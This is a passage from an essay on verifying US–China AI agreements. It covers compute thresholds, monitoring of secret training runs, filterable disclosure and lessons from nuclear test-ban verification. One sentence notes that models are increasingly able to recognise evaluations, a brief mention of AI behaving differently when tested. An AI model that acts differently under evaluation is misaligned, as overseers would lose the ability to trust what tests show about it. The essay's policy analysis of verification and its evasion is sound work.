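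He concludes that a technically better monitor can shrink the room for agreement. Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also expect assurance technologies to make agreements possible that rivals would otherwise refuse.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests that the fear of leaks is well founded. Harack's tools would address this fear, because a state has less reason to restrict a check that reveals only an agreed result. But zero-knowledge proofs of full training runs currently require far too much computation, and nobody has built a neutral data centre. A state will also judge a new tool by the worst it might leak, so the tool has to be secure and the state has to believe that it is.

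Restricting a verifier's access does not always increase its uncertainty. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell two types of missile apart without seeing the warheads. If a check can answer the right question, the verifier loses nothing by not seeing the rest. This supports optimism about verifying declared runs, but it helps little with undeclared compute, because the verifier cannot check a data centre it does not know about.

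History offers examples for and against the claim about domestic opponents. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections fits it well. But Washington and Moscow later accepted limited inspections and then extended them, so remaining doubt can also lead governments to improve a system gradually. A government that wants stronger proof also doesn't have to make the other side disclose more, since it can spend more on its own satellites and informants.

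Whether better analysis helps depends on how much it improves detection relative to how much it improves spying. In the earlier illustrative calculation, deterrence needed a 25% chance of detection, and the prover would accept up to 40%. If AI analysis made each disclosure 1.5 times as useful for detection but twice as damaging, the prover would accept only up to 30%. If it made each disclosure twice as useful but 1.5 times as damaging, the limit would rise to 53%. Daley and his more hopeful counterparts therefore disagree about a ratio that nobody has measured for an AI agreement.

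In Gan's model of a mutual pause, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The model leaves out leaks, so it supports the hopeful view only if cheaper monitoring does not also expose more secrets.

The four steps describe a real danger, but the loop can be broken at several points. Daley himself hopes to slow it, mainly by changing what monitoring systems reveal.

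### Separating compliance from other secrets

Daley calls this requirement filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other secrets would not meet this standard.

For example, the secretariat could collect an hourly reading from each of 10,000 chips, or 87.6 million readings a year. Alternatively, a device inside the data centre could compare the readings with the developer's declarations and send the secretariat only a weekly "match" or "no match", which adds up to 52 messages a year. Both sides would have to trust the device, but a rival would have much less material to analyse.

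As with tests at an evaluation site, each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so weekly answers to five questions would reveal at most 260 bits a year. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design that would let banks prove fair lending to their supervisors without revealing their lending models, uses the same limit. If the supervisor wants figures rather than a pass or fail, the design would need to blur them with random noise.

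Such a limit weakens the last step of the feedback loop, because even a much better AI system cannot extract more than those 260 bits. But a rival that learned from an answer that a large run had just stopped unexpectedly might see a good moment to push ahead. The limit also does not cover what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. He accepts that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could filter what a hostile state learns, since such a state could repeat its questions for years and combine the answers with other data. He therefore wants the secretariat's engineers to test for these attacks, and to limit how long anyone keeps the records.

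### Who decides what is adequate

Tests could show how often monitoring misses a secret training run, but not how many misses are acceptable. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Detection limits and false alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable answers, and political leaders then decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept.

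One dispute was over whether a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, which would weaken the tremor. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the construction work and any other signs the test produced. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of successful cheating was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of the work and the consequences of discovery. Both sides made technical arguments, but science alone could not determine how much risk of undetected cheating to accept.

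The same could happen with training runs. Suppose joint tests found that monitoring would catch 90% of secret runs above 10²⁶ operations at least 14 days before they ended. Supporters could argue that in Gan's model, a detection rate of only about 32% is enough for deterrence. Opponents could say that missing one run in ten is too dangerous if a single run might decide the race. Both sides could accept the 90% figure, and more precise tests would not settle the argument.

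Governments would also have to decide how to count a run that several companies share and how quickly the system must detect a violation. Daley expects some objections to expose real faults and others to be "killer amendments", demands that look like engineering requirements but are meant to defeat the agreement. Opponents can keep making such demands because they can almost always think of one more way to cheat.

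To make this harder, he proposes that the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for. Independent teams would repeat the tests, disclose who funded them and publish uncertainty ranges. A panel trusted by both governments would handle methods too sensitive to publish, so that the published tests did not teach anyone how to cheat. This would work only if both governments trusted the panel, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Even so, separating tested objections from untested ones would help.

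### What verification cannot supply

Even a reliable and filterable system would be useless if one side did not want to give warning. Daley thinks both sides might want to give it if they expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead brought lasting dominance, the country behind would welcome warning, but the leader would give up part of its advantage by providing it. Nuclear rivals could accept some limits because each remained vulnerable to the other, but an AI race might not leave both sides vulnerable.

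Closely matched rivals seem the most likely to value warning, but in Gan's model of a pause they are also harder to monitor in time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

A government also needs to be able to respond in time to make a difference. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it finds a secret run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on a series of penalties, from closer inspections to the loss of market access.

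The choice of penalties matters more in an agreement to declare training runs than in a pause. If one country breaks a pause, the other can threaten to start training again. Under a declaration agreement both are already training, so if the agreement ended, the violator would mainly lose the other country's warnings. The violator also gains less than it would by breaking a pause, because it could have done the same run openly and gains only secrecy. Deterring a country that values surprise more than warnings would therefore require an additional penalty.

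Penalties also have to work quickly without punishing an innocent fault. A 29-day run could finish while the parties spent a month debating whether a broken sensor or a secret run had caused an alarm. They might first require the developer to let monitors in within two days, which would be a small burden on an honest developer, and cut off trade only after an investigation. If the developer refused, the other government would have grounds to act sooner.

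Third, verification cannot keep the threshold meaningful. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a particular ability, a developer can train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations without having to declare it. Finished models can also improve without more training. For both reasons, Daley treats training compute as a useful near-term warning sign that the parties would have to revise.

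The two governments could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but 100,000 chips could finish a run of that size in under three days. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could do it in 289 days, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should remain workable for longer, because few factories make advanced chips and inspectors can monitor each chip individually. A lower threshold would also require more declarations, which would reveal more about how each developer works.

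The parties could also test finished models for unexpected abilities. Scher lists such tests among the ways to check restrictions on AI research, but warns that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation. The verifier also could not test a model that a developer had kept secret.

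### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at their presidents' summit in 2023 and at a separate meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). That November, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

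In September 2026, after another summit, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a new dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires the two countries to declare their training runs or gives them a way to check what they tell each other.

The dialogue could still provide a place to plan joint research. Bucknall and colleagues compared several areas of AI safety by how likely cooperation was to improve a rival's AI, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage. They found that verification methods may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Rivals have shared technology of this kind before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.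 The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Joint tests can also begin before governments agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks two decades is far too slow for AI and proposes short rounds of testing. These could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Each country could, for instance, hide a training run in one of its own data centres and measure how long its monitors took to find it. The two countries could then compare detection times and leaks without opening a data centre to each other.
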